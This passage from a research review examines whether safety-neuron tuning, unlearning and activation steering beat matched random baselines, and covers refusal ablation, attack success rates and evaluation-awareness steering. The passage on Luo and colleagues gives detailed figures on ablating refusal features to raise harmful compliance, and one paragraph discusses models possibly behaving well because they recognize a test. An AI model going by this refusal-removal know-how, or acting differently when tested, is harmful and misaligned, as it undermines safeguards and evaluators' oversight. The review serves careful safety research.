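| Safety neurons removed | 51.23% | 58.44% |
| Random neurons trained | 7.66% | 7.34% |
| Safety neurons trained | 6.19% | 5.47% |
| Ordinary LoRA, no mask | 7.22% | 6.88% |

Removing the safety neurons raised ASR by 21 points for images and 39 for text, while removing random neurons lowered it by 5 points for images and raised it by 1 for text. Scores on mathematics and general image understanding were about the same whichever set was removed.

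In the training test, most of the difference between selected and random neurons disappears. Training random neurons achieved 94% of the improvement from training selected ones for images (23.05 of 24.52 points) and 87% for text (12.23 of 14.10 points). Training random neurons also did nearly as well as ordinary LoRA, which trained almost four times as many parameters.

Shi and colleagues conclude from these figures that the safety neurons are "effective and irreplaceable targets". "Effective" is fair, since the safety neurons had the lowest ASR in both columns, but replacing them with random neurons raised the ASR by less than two points.

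Even those two points may not come from the choice of neurons. Each column rests on about 2,500 test items. If we treat the items as independent, the gaps of 1.47 and 1.87 points are about 2.1 and 2.7 standard errors, which would normally be significant. But this calculation covers only variation over prompts, not variation over random sets of neurons. The paper lists one random seed and doesn't report how many random sets were used. With a single set, p can't go below 0.5, and another draw might have scored 6% or 9%. The removal test suggests that random sets do vary, because removing one set of random neurons shifted ASR for images by 4.6 points, about three times the 1.47-point gap.

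The comparison may also have favored the safety neurons. Shi and colleagues tried four values for the share of neurons to select and kept 3%, which gave the lowest ASR. They seem to have chosen this value on the test data, because its figures are identical to those in the main results. They apparently tried random neurons only once, at the learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ used throughout the study. Still, the choice of neurons may well help a little, since the advantage appeared for both kinds of risk and the masked method also beat ordinary LoRA on two other models.

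A random-neuron baseline may help most with judging side effects. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, ordinary LoRA cut the image understanding score from 47.1 to 30.0, while training the safety neurons raised it to 51.0. Only ASR was reported for the training test with random neurons, so they might have preserved the model's abilities equally well because so few rows changed.

### The missing control for SN-Tune and NeST

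Zhao and colleagues' strong result in the removal test is therefore weak evidence that SN-Tune trains the right neurons. The missing control, training random neurons, would have been unusually quick. At two minutes per run, training 20 random sets would take about 40 minutes. Testing each model with automated jailbreaks would take longer, but a first comparison could use only plain harmful requests.

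A matched control for NeST requires more care because Behrouzi and colleagues train one correction per group of neurons. The control would need the same number of random neurons in each layer, divided into groups of the same sizes, so that both versions train the same number of parameters. A stricter control would shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels across prompts, refit the probe, and repeat the selection and grouping. If corrections trained on the resulting neurons lowered ASR to about 1%, the training data and the grouping would explain NeST's success, and the probe would add little.

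A fully random set of neurons might not be the best random baseline. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* reports "interference neurons", which hold back safety improvements when researchers train them along with the rest. If such neurons are common, a random set will include some, and a search could beat it merely by leaving them out. Drawing the random set from a pool without interference neurons would show whether the search does more than avoid them.

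## Tests where the location is known

Random neurons sometimes do almost as well as chosen ones, as they did when Shi and colleagues trained both. This could mean that the choice of neurons matters little for that intervention, or that it matters a lot and the search picked the wrong ones. Drawing more random sets doesn't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same result.

Researchers can remove this doubt by choosing the location themselves. They train a model on new facts while letting only certain weights change, then check whether an intervention works better on those weights than on others. So far they have done this mostly with unlearning, which means making a trained model forget some facts (the forget set) while it keeps others (the retain set). Invented facts suit these tests because they can't have been in the model's earlier training data.

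### Tracing facts and editing them

The first strong evidence that a fact's location may be a poor guide to editing it came from natural facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knows, such as the country a university is in, and located each one by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of the prompt so that the model loses the answer. It then copies the original activations back in at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

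tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

They then edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to W_down in a single layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. It would be positive if facts were easiest to edit where tracing finds them. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

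These figures partly reflect ROME's high average rewrite score, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, including erasing a fact, with several editing methods. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

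A defender of localization could still reply that causal tracing finds the wrong places.

### Random vectors against three locating methods

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) began with an ordinary random control. The group, which is not the one that retuned LoRA and its variants, had two models forget 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. The units they selected were value vectors, the rows of W_down through which neurons write to the residual stream.

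They compared three ways of choosing 10% of these vectors. Activations ranks them by the product of activation and row length, the measure of influence that Shi and colleagues use. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from those on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much changing each vector would help forgetting and subtracts the expected damage to other knowledge. The training objective, NPO, lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, relative to the original model.

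Unlearning methods trade forgetting against retention, so a comparison at one stopping point can favor whichever method happened to stop at a better balance. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights from before and after unlearning,

W(α) = (1 − α) W_before + α W_after

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each mixture they measured extraction strength, which is 1 − k/n if the model needs the first k tokens of an n-token answer before it completes the rest correctly. They plotted forgetting (one minus extraction strength on the forget set) against retention (extraction strength on the retain set). The area under this curve is the first measure, AUES, and a higher value is better.

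The second, MU95, measures forgetting at a fixed loss of usefulness. It is TOFU's forgetting score for the mixture at which TOFU's general usefulness score has fallen to 95% of its original value. MU95 scores are negative, and values nearer zero are better.

| Vectors trained | AUES, Llama 3.1 8B | MU95, Llama 3.1 8B | AUES, OLMo 2 7B | MU95, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
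| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors had the best score in every column. On Llama, WAGLE's AUES was only 0.004 lower, within the variation among the three random sets, but on OLMo the gaps were far larger than that variation. In two follow-up tests on Llama, one with 5% of the vectors and one with another unlearning objective, WAGLE was 0.005 ahead on AUES but still behind on MU95. Tuning may explain part of the result, because the researchers set each learning rate to reach almost complete forgetting rather than the best trade-off. On Llama, the random vectors therefore trained at six times the rate of Activations and WAGLE.

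Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) later found much the same in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, where they compared their own selection method with ten others, including random selection, on data derived from TOFU. The margins they report imply that random selection beat seven of the other nine under both objectives tested and trailed the remaining two by less than 0.01.

### Unlearning in a planted location

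These results are bad news for the locating methods, but they don't tell us whether a perfect one would help. In their second experiment, Lee and colleagues made the location known in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, with every weight free to change. This model has never seen the forget set, so it is what ideal unlearning would produce.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors across the whole model and trained on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
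3. They made the model unlearn the forget set by training either the planted vectors or another random 10% from the rest of the model.

They repeated this with five random seeds, four unlearning objectives and both models. Of the 16 comparisons on AUES and MU95, the planted vectors did better in nine and worse in seven. Average AUES never differed by more than 0.007, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. On LUME, a set of invented personal records, AUES was 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for random ones (p = 0.44).

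High p-values don't prove that the two locations are equally good. AUES had a standard deviation of 0.011 to 0.030 across seeds, so a test with five seeds could easily miss an advantage of 0.01. It would probably have detected one as large as the gaps of 0.04 to 0.07 between random vectors and the locating methods on OLMo. Poor localization is therefore unlikely to be the only reason those methods did worse than random vectors.

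The location was real, since resetting the planted vectors to their values before step 2 would give back the ideal model exactly. Other vectors can nevertheless do the job because the output of a feed-forward network is a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its value vector. If planting changed the vectors in a set T by Δᵢ, it added Σ aᵢΔᵢ over T to the output. Training a different set R can cancel this by finding changes δⱼ such that

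Σ aⱼδⱼ (over R) ≈ −Σ aᵢΔᵢ (over T)

on the prompts about the forgotten facts. The planted vectors stay as they were, but they no longer affect the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this possibility almost directly. They dropped the usual objectives and trained each feed-forward network's output to match the ideal model's. Random vectors came roughly as close as the planted ones.

Where a model stores a behavior is therefore a different question from where training can change it. In another planted test, Qian and colleagues put synthetic facts into either a LoRA adapter or Qwen2.5-7B's own weights. Their locating method identified which one held a fact with an AUROC of 0.981. But unlearning worked better in the adapter for 35 of the 36 facts, regardless of where the fact was stored, so the place that held the fact was the better place to train for only 17 of them.

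### Choosing components by mechanism

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization does help if it finds the right stage of the computation. Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the answer, so they tend to favor later layers that turn knowledge into an answer of a certain form. Editing those layers may stop the model from answering one form of the question but leave the knowledge available for answering other forms.

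They searched for the earlier stage at which the model looks up the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained linear probes on the activations after each layer and selected the feed-forward networks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a more varied set of facts, they intervened on the activations to find the feed-forward networks that feed into the later components that produce the answer.

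The controls were random components, random feed-forward networks, all feed-forward networks and the whole model. The random sets had the same number of parameters as the lookup layers and the sets chosen by output. In one test, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. A good result is low accuracy on those players and high accuracy on other athletes.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original question | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
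|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5 |
| All feed-forward networks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching (by output) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing (by output) | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2 |

Most of the differences don't show up on the original question. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing, reduced accuracy on it to zero, but the model still picked the right sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues also tested edits that instead replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with false ones. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models edited using causal tracing or across the whole model.

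Editing the random components barely made the model forget anything, but this probably had more to do with training than with location. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, and gave the random components the settings for causal tracing. The random feed-forward networks are a fairer control because they had the same settings as the lookup layers. The lookup layers still did better than these networks on multiple-choice questions after every kind of edit.

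To see whether the facts would come back, the researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten sports after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. However, the paper's appendix describes the whole model, all feed-forward networks and both random controls as "competitive" with the lookup layers on this test. The result is stronger evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output than for choosing the lookup layers.

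### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted knowledge on a much larger scale, in OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights. They then continued pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text, which could update every weight, and text about these people, which a mask limited to the weights of each person's group. The models had to forget the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers of people in three groups and keep those of people in the other three, so 15% of the eligible weights held the facts to forget.

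They tested AlphaEdit, which edits chosen feed-forward layers while trying to protect other facts; MemFlex; and SimNPO, a relative of NPO that doesn't search for a location. For comparison, a method called OracleGrad trained only the planted weights, with an objective that makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. Localization precision is the probability that a method changed a random planted weight more than a random other weight, or reversed more of what planting had done to it, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for email addresses on the smaller model:

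| Method | Forget set, tokens still correct | Retain set, tokens still correct | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

No ordinary method changed the planted weights noticeably more than the other weights in either model or for any of the four kinds of data. SimNPO was still fairly effective at unlearning, which fits the finding that unlearning doesn't have to happen where the facts are stored.

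Boglioni and colleagues then tried to bring the facts back by training the models to answer questions about other invented people. They counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details appeared at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the least, SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a lot. They conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But for phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad, even though its precision was barely above chance.

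The study has no random control for OracleGrad, which differs from SimNPO in its objective, how many weights it trains, and which ones. On the larger model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad changed it by less than two, but SimNPO also trained at twice the learning rate. Training a random 15% of the weights with OracleGrad's objective would show how much of its advantage comes from knowing the location.

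### Whether the results conflict

Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues varied different things, although they seem to disagree about whether localization helps. Guo's group compared depths. Lee's group drew both the planted and the random vectors from the whole model, so both sets had about the same share of every layer and the experiment couldn't detect an advantage of one depth over another. Hase and colleagues likewise found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, while the traced location of the individual fact hardly mattered. All three results are consistent with the view that the stage of the computation an intervention changes matters much more than which neurons at that stage hold the fact.

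No study here tests whether unlearning in the planted location withstands retraining better than unlearning in random vectors. Lee and colleagues compared the two on the trade-off between forgetting and retention but didn't retrain their models afterwards, and *LACUNA* includes a relearning attack but no random control. If unlearning in random vectors works by cancelling the planted ones, the facts are still in the model, and further training might undo the cancellation. Unlearning in the planted location could then be more durable, even though the two look equal before retraining.

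Deleting a known location gives some indirect support. In the pretraining study by Shilov and colleagues, models relearned the deleted knowledge much more slowly than after RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced this way of planting knowledge with masked gradients, reports that deletion in a small model was only about as robust as RMU after correcting for the general damage deletion caused. Because deletion removes the planted weights outright, it may also be more durable than training them.

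### From facts to refusal

A fact is a narrow association that matters for a few prompts, while refusal is one kind of response to a huge variety of prompts, which the model must first recognize as harmful. The direction of change usually differs too, since unlearning removes something the model has, while SN-Tune and NeST add refusals it doesn't yet give. The closest counterpart to unlearning is removing refusal from a safe model.

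Refusal may also be more localized than factual knowledge. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that later work questions whether "knowledge neurons" localize facts, whereas the safety neurons of Chen and colleagues were stable across repeated searches. However, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) traced the refusal of harmful text to a small number of neurons but could not do the same for harmful images.

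An experiment on truthfulness suggests that the distinction between where a model stores something and where it can be changed also applies to broad behaviors. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used linear probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. Steering at these heads made answers more truthful and informative than steering at 16 random sets of heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). They then replaced the steering vectors with stronger edits, trained on pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, the same random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the heads. Of 24 heads they picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

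The random control gave opposite results depending on how good the intervention was. Shi and colleagues' removal and training tests follow a similar pattern, so a near tie with random neurons in training doesn't show that a search found the wrong neurons.

The planted setting is artificial, which limits how far these results carry over. Researchers chose the locations at random, whereas ordinary training may put knowledge where the model can use it most easily, and those places could be harder to replace. Lee and colleagues also froze the rest of the model during planting and worked only with feed-forward networks. The planted regions are also large. Boglioni and colleagues found that 1% or 2% of the weights was too little to memorize their data, so they used 5%, ten times the 0.5% that SN-Tune trains. With so many weights available, a random set may compensate more easily.

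Planting refusal itself would be a more direct test. Researchers could teach a base model to refuse by training only a known set of neurons, and check whether the searches used by SN-Tune and NeST find that set. They could then train those neurons and, separately, random sets of the same size to resist new jailbreaks, and compare the attack success rates and how well the refusals survive further training.

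## Random directions and matched strength for steering

For steering, the counterpart of a random set of neurons is a random vector. To be a proper control, it must have the same length as the steering vector and be added at the same layer and tokens. If it changes the model's behavior just as much, the steering vector's effect comes from its length, not its direction.

Strength also matters in comparisons between two chosen methods. One method may steer more strongly than the other, or in more layers, and either difference can be mistaken for an advantage of its directions.

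### Why any large push can change behavior

Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step. Suppose a push at right angles to an activation h has length ρ‖h‖. The sum of the two then has length √(1 + ρ²) ‖h‖, so after rescaling, the original content shrinks to

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

of its former size. That is 96% for ρ = 0.3 and 71% for ρ = 1, where the push takes up as much of the next step's input as the text does.

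A random vector is usually nearly orthogonal to any given direction. In d dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for 2,560-dimensional activations. Adding a random vector therefore barely moves an activation along the refusal direction. But it also moves the activation slightly along every other direction that later layers use, and these small errors can together disrupt a behavior that depends on a narrow margin. Refusal is sometimes that fragile. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random directions alone raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. A chosen vector that shifts compliance by five points may therefore have no more effect than a random one.

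Some steering vectors easily outperform random directions. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B toward using analogies and raised its overall score from about 3.2 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left the score at 3.22 at every strength tested. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed directions for withholding an answer, for instance because a question is ambiguous or asks about something that doesn't exist. Adding or subtracting these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B changed how often the model abstained. Random directions produced no clear trend, though that control was run only once. At the largest strength, more than 10% of answers were repetitive or failed in similar ways, so results at that strength are weak evidence about abstention.

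### Isotropic vectors and directions the model uses

The usual random vector is isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. To draw one, a researcher samples each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution and divides the result by its length. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which an isotropic vector doesn't reflect. It might disrupt the model unusually badly because it pushes activations where they never normally go, or it might do very little because most of what it adds has little effect on later layers. Directions taken from an SAE avoid this problem because the SAE learned them from the model's own activations.

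Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, ran both controls. (This is a different group from those that retuned LoRA and tested unlearning in planted locations.) They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address, and trained SAEs at three layers of each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data, they took the most active features near the personal data and selected the one that most reduced the log-probability of the correct data. They then pushed against that feature:

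h′ = h − 2 z d

where z is the feature's activation at a token and d its direction. The control pushed equally hard at the same tokens, along a random direction r of length one:

h′ = h − 2 ‖z d‖ r

Results are averaged over three isotropic directions, and some cases were also tested with 20 directions from other features of the same SAE. The table shows three cases in which the data to suppress were names. A larger fall in log-probability means stronger suppression.

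| Model and layer | Selected feature | Isotropic directions | SAE directions that beat the selected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |

At layer 20 of Gemma, random isotropic directions suppressed all four kinds of data better than the selected feature did, by factors of about 3 to 12. The selected feature also did worse than random directions on the examples used to select it, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The selection rule may be partly responsible. It compared candidates at their natural strengths, and more active features produce larger interventions, so the rule may have favored features for the size of their interventions rather than the effectiveness of their directions.

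At layer 8 of Llama, the selected feature suppressed names more than twice as well as isotropic directions, but most of the other SAE directions did even better. By the ranking formula used for random neurons, p = 15/21 = 0.71. With only the isotropic control, the feature would have wrongly looked like a success. At layer 16, the selected feature beat both controls, with p = 1/21 = 0.048.

Seventeen of the 36 cases succeeded when the only criterion was a fall of at least 0.3 in log-probability. Lee and colleagues also required the correct data to drop in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the selected feature to have at least five times the effect of random isotropic directions on both measures. Only the layer-16 case met all these criteria. A factor of five is demanding, since a feature with three times the effect of a random direction would still be fairly specific, but lowering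 the factor to two let only two more cases pass. The layer-16 intervention changed accuracy on three benchmarks by at most one point, while suppressing names at Gemma's layer 20 and at a middle layer of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points.

A follow-up test in the same study is less damning than it seems. The researchers chose features by how often they were active, removed each one at the token before the personal data, and measured the effect that remained. For 146 of 150 features, this was within a factor of two of the effect that remained after removing a random direction. But removing a random direction may change very little. For email addresses in Qwen3-8B, the effect was 2.466 both before and after. When neither removal does much, the remaining effects are bound to be similar, so this test shows that the features had little influence at that token, not that they acted like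 large random pushes.

A control vector can also be built from pairs of texts on an unrelated subject, so that it differs from an ordinary steering vector only in the concept it represents. Such controls have mattered in AI companies' safety evaluations, where one concern is that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. According to a passage quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety testing, that it suppressed representations of evaluation awareness and measured the effect on alignment tests.

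Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on another model, GLM-5, and added control vectors. gentic.news reports that vectors derived from unrelated pairs of texts could have effects just as large as vectors meant to target evaluation awareness. So a change in behavior under steering is weak evidence that the model had been behaving well because it detected the test, since the change could be a general response to disturbed activations.

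### Giving random vectors the same search

Equal tuning budgets matter for random vectors too, because researchers normally try several layers and strengths for a steering vector and report the best.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave both the same search. They wanted models to answer questions in other languages more accurately when the worked examples in the prompt were in English. Their language vector is a difference of means between parallel texts in the two languages. For each language, they tried six layers, four strengths and four choices of tokens, 96 combinations in all, and picked the best on validation questions. If none beat the unsteered model, they left it unsteered. These are the accuracies on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, averaged over 14 languages:

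| Model | No steering | Random vectors, tuned | Language vectors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.38% | 63.37% | 64.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.81% | 75.32% | 75.51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.73% | 73.37% | 74.66% |

Random vectors came within 0.19 to 1.29 points of the language vectors. They produced about two-thirds of the language vectors' gain on Llama, nearly three-quarters on the smaller Qwen model and a third on the larger Qwen model. The search didn't use the test questions, so lucky validation scores can't explain this, although gains of half a point may still be chance. Without the random vectors, readers would naturally have credited the whole gain of two to three points on Llama to information about language.

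The vectors' lengths differed in this comparison because every random vector had length one before scaling. Kirtane and Huang matched the lengths in a second test, on mathematical word problems in 12 languages. Llama scored 61.01% without steering, 62.43% with random vectors and 65.87% with the correct language's vector. Random vectors therefore account for 1.4 points of the 4.9-point gain, and the choice of direction accounts for the rest. Vectors from the most closely related language scored 63.59%, and those from the most distant one scored 62.10%, slightly below random. This pattern is good evidence that the direction matters.

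Random vectors can be even stronger baselines when a method adapts its strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lets the strength depend on the context instead of fixing it for every prompt. A random direction at each layer, or even a single neuron, was then competitive with carefully chosen directions on six of 11 tasks. Presumably much of the useful information was in when and how strongly to steer. The chosen directions did less damage to other abilities in steering for mathematics, which is a reason to prefer them, but the target score doesn't measure that damage.

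Searching over many layers or directions can also make random directions look predictive when a method reads activations instead of steering them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, and checked whether it predicts when a model will mention being tested. The strongest correlation at any layer was 0.188, on Qwen3-32B, which would normally be clearly significant with 1,000 prompts. But the best random direction at any layer reached 0.134 on the same model, and on four of the six models the best random direction did better than the computed one. This baseline took the best of ten random directions per layer, so it was stricter than one given an equal search, but it shows how large a correlation searching alone can produce.

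### Equal effect and equal perturbation

If two methods both beat random vectors, comparing them at default strengths does little to show which one controls the model more precisely, because the weaker intervention will usually do less damage. One solution is to match them by effect. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does this across seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It adjusts each method until all reach the same average score for a concept such as truthfulness, then compares how much worse the steered models predict ordinary text.

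The other solution is to match the size of the change in the activations. Relative perturbation expresses this size as a share of the original activation's length:

relative perturbation = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

A value of 0.2 means that the intervention moved the activation by a fifth of its length. A method that has a larger effect at the same perturbation size is more efficient, and papers often take this efficiency as a sign that the method acts on the right parts.

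Luo and colleagues used both kinds of matching to compare SAE features with a dense direction, a difference of means that generally changes every coordinate. They tested models that already refuse harmful requests. Their target score is the share of normally refused prompts that the model answered with coherent text judged unsafe, so a higher score means a stronger effect on refusal. The dense method used the whole refusal direction, while the SAE method ablated the features most closely aligned with that direction, all at a single layer.

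On Gemma-2-9B, SAE ablation and dense steering had similar target scores because they were matched on that score. The differences were 0.015, 0.002 and −0.010, none distinguishable from zero. The methods can still differ in how much they damage the model's abilities. At a target score of about 0.15, SAE ablation preserved slightly more ability than dense steering, by 0.006 on MMLU and 0.020 on GSM8K. At about 0.20, it preserved less, by 0.022 and 0.047.

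Matching by perturbation gave a clearer result, but the result depended on where the dense vector was applied. The table shows the SAE's target score minus each dense version's score.

| Relative perturbation | Dense vector in all layers | Dense vector in the SAE's layer | Dense vector in the SAE's layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| about 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
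| about 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

SAE features outperformed the usual baseline, a dense vector added in every layer, by 0.066 to 0.104. When the dense vector was added only at the SAE's layer, the features did worse than it by a statistically significant 0.034 to 0.286, except in one case where the deficit was 0.006 and not significant.

The sign flips because the first comparison equalizes only the total perturbation. The SAE intervention applies all of it at one layer, while the all-layer vector spreads it over the whole model, including layers where steering along the refusal direction may have little effect. At a total of about 0.30, the all-layer vector had a strength coefficient of 0.15, compared with 0.31 for the single-layer version. The same dense direction scored about 0.15 when applied at all layers and 0.496 when applied at one. That difference of about 0.35 is larger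 than the 0.287 gap between the single-layer dense direction and the SAE, which scored 0.209.

The last column tests another explanation, that the dense vector won by using directions unavailable to the SAE. Luo and colleagues projected it onto the subspace spanned by the selected features' directions, keeping only the part that a combination of those features could produce. If S is the subspace and r the refusal direction, the share of r's length that remains is

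coverage = ‖proj_S(r)‖ / ‖r‖

This was 0.68 for 400 features, 0.75 for 800 and 0.84 for 1,600. The projected vector still matched or beat SAE ablation at every perturbation. Ablation probably wastes some of its perturbation because each feature's direction also has components unrelated to refusal.

High coverage partly reflects the size of the subspace, though, because even a random subspace contains a good part of any direction if it is large enough. A random subspace with k of d dimensions covers about √(k/d) of a direction. Gemma's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so chance coverage is about 0.33, 0.47 and 0.67 for the three sizes. The smallest set covers about twice as much of the refusal direction as chance would, while the largest covers only about a quarter more than chance. Matching the subspace therefore constrains the dense vector less as the number of features grows.

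### Where the single-layer baseline is missing

The SAE's lead over all-layer steering was much larger on two other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.30 to 0.38 at equal perturbation. On Gemma-2-27B, the SAE scored 0.752 at a perturbation of 0.275, while the weakest dense setting scored 0.433 at a perturbation of 0.603. Luo and colleagues didn't run the single-layer dense baseline on either model, so we don't know whether the SAE would also beat that baseline.

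The researchers argue that the dense vector on Llama was not simply too weak, because even a perturbation of 0.77, more than double the SAE's, gave a score of only 0.057. But strengthening the vector across all layers doesn't test whether concentrating it in one layer would work. On Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer vector also looked weak until the researchers concentrated it. Llama may well represent refusal differently, as they suggest, but finding out requires running the missing single-layer baseline. For the 27B model, every dense setting had a larger perturbation than the SAE's, so the comparison wasn't matched even in total size.

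The SAE also led on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, by 0.060 to 0.174, but it lowered the GSM8K score by 0.44 to 0.50, and a second judge rejected most of its apparent successes.

The study also ablates random features as a control. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the 1,600 selected features gave a target score of 0.219, compared with 0.015 for 1,600 random features, so the selected features clearly have more to do with refusal. But ablating the random features also cut GSM8K from 0.70 to 0.38. MMLU fell only from 0.692 to 0.681, so checking the controls with MMLU alone would have missed the damage.

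The random-feature control matches the number of features but not the size of the perturbation. On Gemma-2-27B, the random features changed the activations by only 0.020, compared with 0.275 for the selected ones, so their lack of effect there is unsurprising. A stricter control would scale up the random features until they changed the activations as much as the selected ones, as Lee and colleagues did for single directions.

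Even the selected features localize the effect only loosely. Removing any one of them raised the target score to at most 0.04, so the effect depended on hundreds of features together. The ranking was fairly stable, with 671 features appearing in the top 800 on all three prompt samples.

### Adding refusal

Safety interventions usually aim to strengthen refusal, so Luo and colleagues also compared the two methods on that task. They started from prompts that Gemma-2-9B mostly answered harmfully, and either added the dense refusal direction or amplified the SAE's refusal features. In this test, lower harmful compliance is better.

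| Relative perturbation | Harmful compliance, dense | Harmful compliance, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.24 | 0.363 | 0.173 | 0.671 | 0.513 |
| 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.117 | 0.675 | 0.398 |
| 0.42 | 0.181 | 0.052 | 0.677 | 0.135 |

The SAE features reduced harmful compliance more than dense steering did at equal perturbation, but dense steering was better at equal effect. It reduced harmful compliance to 0.181 at a perturbation of 0.42 and kept GSM8K at 0.677, while the SAE features reached a similar 0.173 at a perturbation of 0.24 but lowered GSM8K to 0.513.

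A developer would prefer the dense vector here, because users notice lost mathematical ability but not the size of the perturbation. The size of the change in activations is useful for studying localization, but it is a poor measure of damage to the model's abilities, because a small change along directions the model needs for reasoning can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

### Partly random autoencoders

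Comparing selected features with random features from the same trained SAE can show whether the selected ones are special within that SAE, but not whether training it found meaningful directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. One version kept the feature directions random and trained only the rest. Another kept the encoder random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the feature directions move, but only while each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

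They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them on standard tests. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
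| Editing one attribute of an answer without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

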